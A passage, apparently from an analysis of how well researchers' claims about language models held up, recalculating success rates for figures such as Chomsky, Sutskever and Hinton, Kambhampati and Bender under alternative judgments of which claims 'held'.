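- Chomsky's claim about impossible languages rises to "held", because GPT-2 does not reliably draw the line where linguists do.
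- Sutskever and Hinton's claim about prediction rises to "held", on the view that the taxi network did not really predict well.
- Kambhampati's claim that language models cannot plan by themselves rises to "held", on the view that reasoning models are a different kind of system.

Interpretability researchers would then have a success rate of 50%, compared with 47% for everyone else. The linguists' position is even less secure, because if we also accept Bender's reply that "stochastic parrots" is a description rather than a hypothesis, only two of their four claims are testable, and one of those held up. The pioneers would still do badly, with one success in five testable claims, but this is better evidence about four famous people than about pioneers in general.

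Affirmative claims would still hold more often than sceptical ones (69% against 38%), and narrow claims more often than general ones (64% against 42%). Of the nine teams with mixed records, only Kambhampati's would then have a general claim that held, and two of its other general claims would still not hold.
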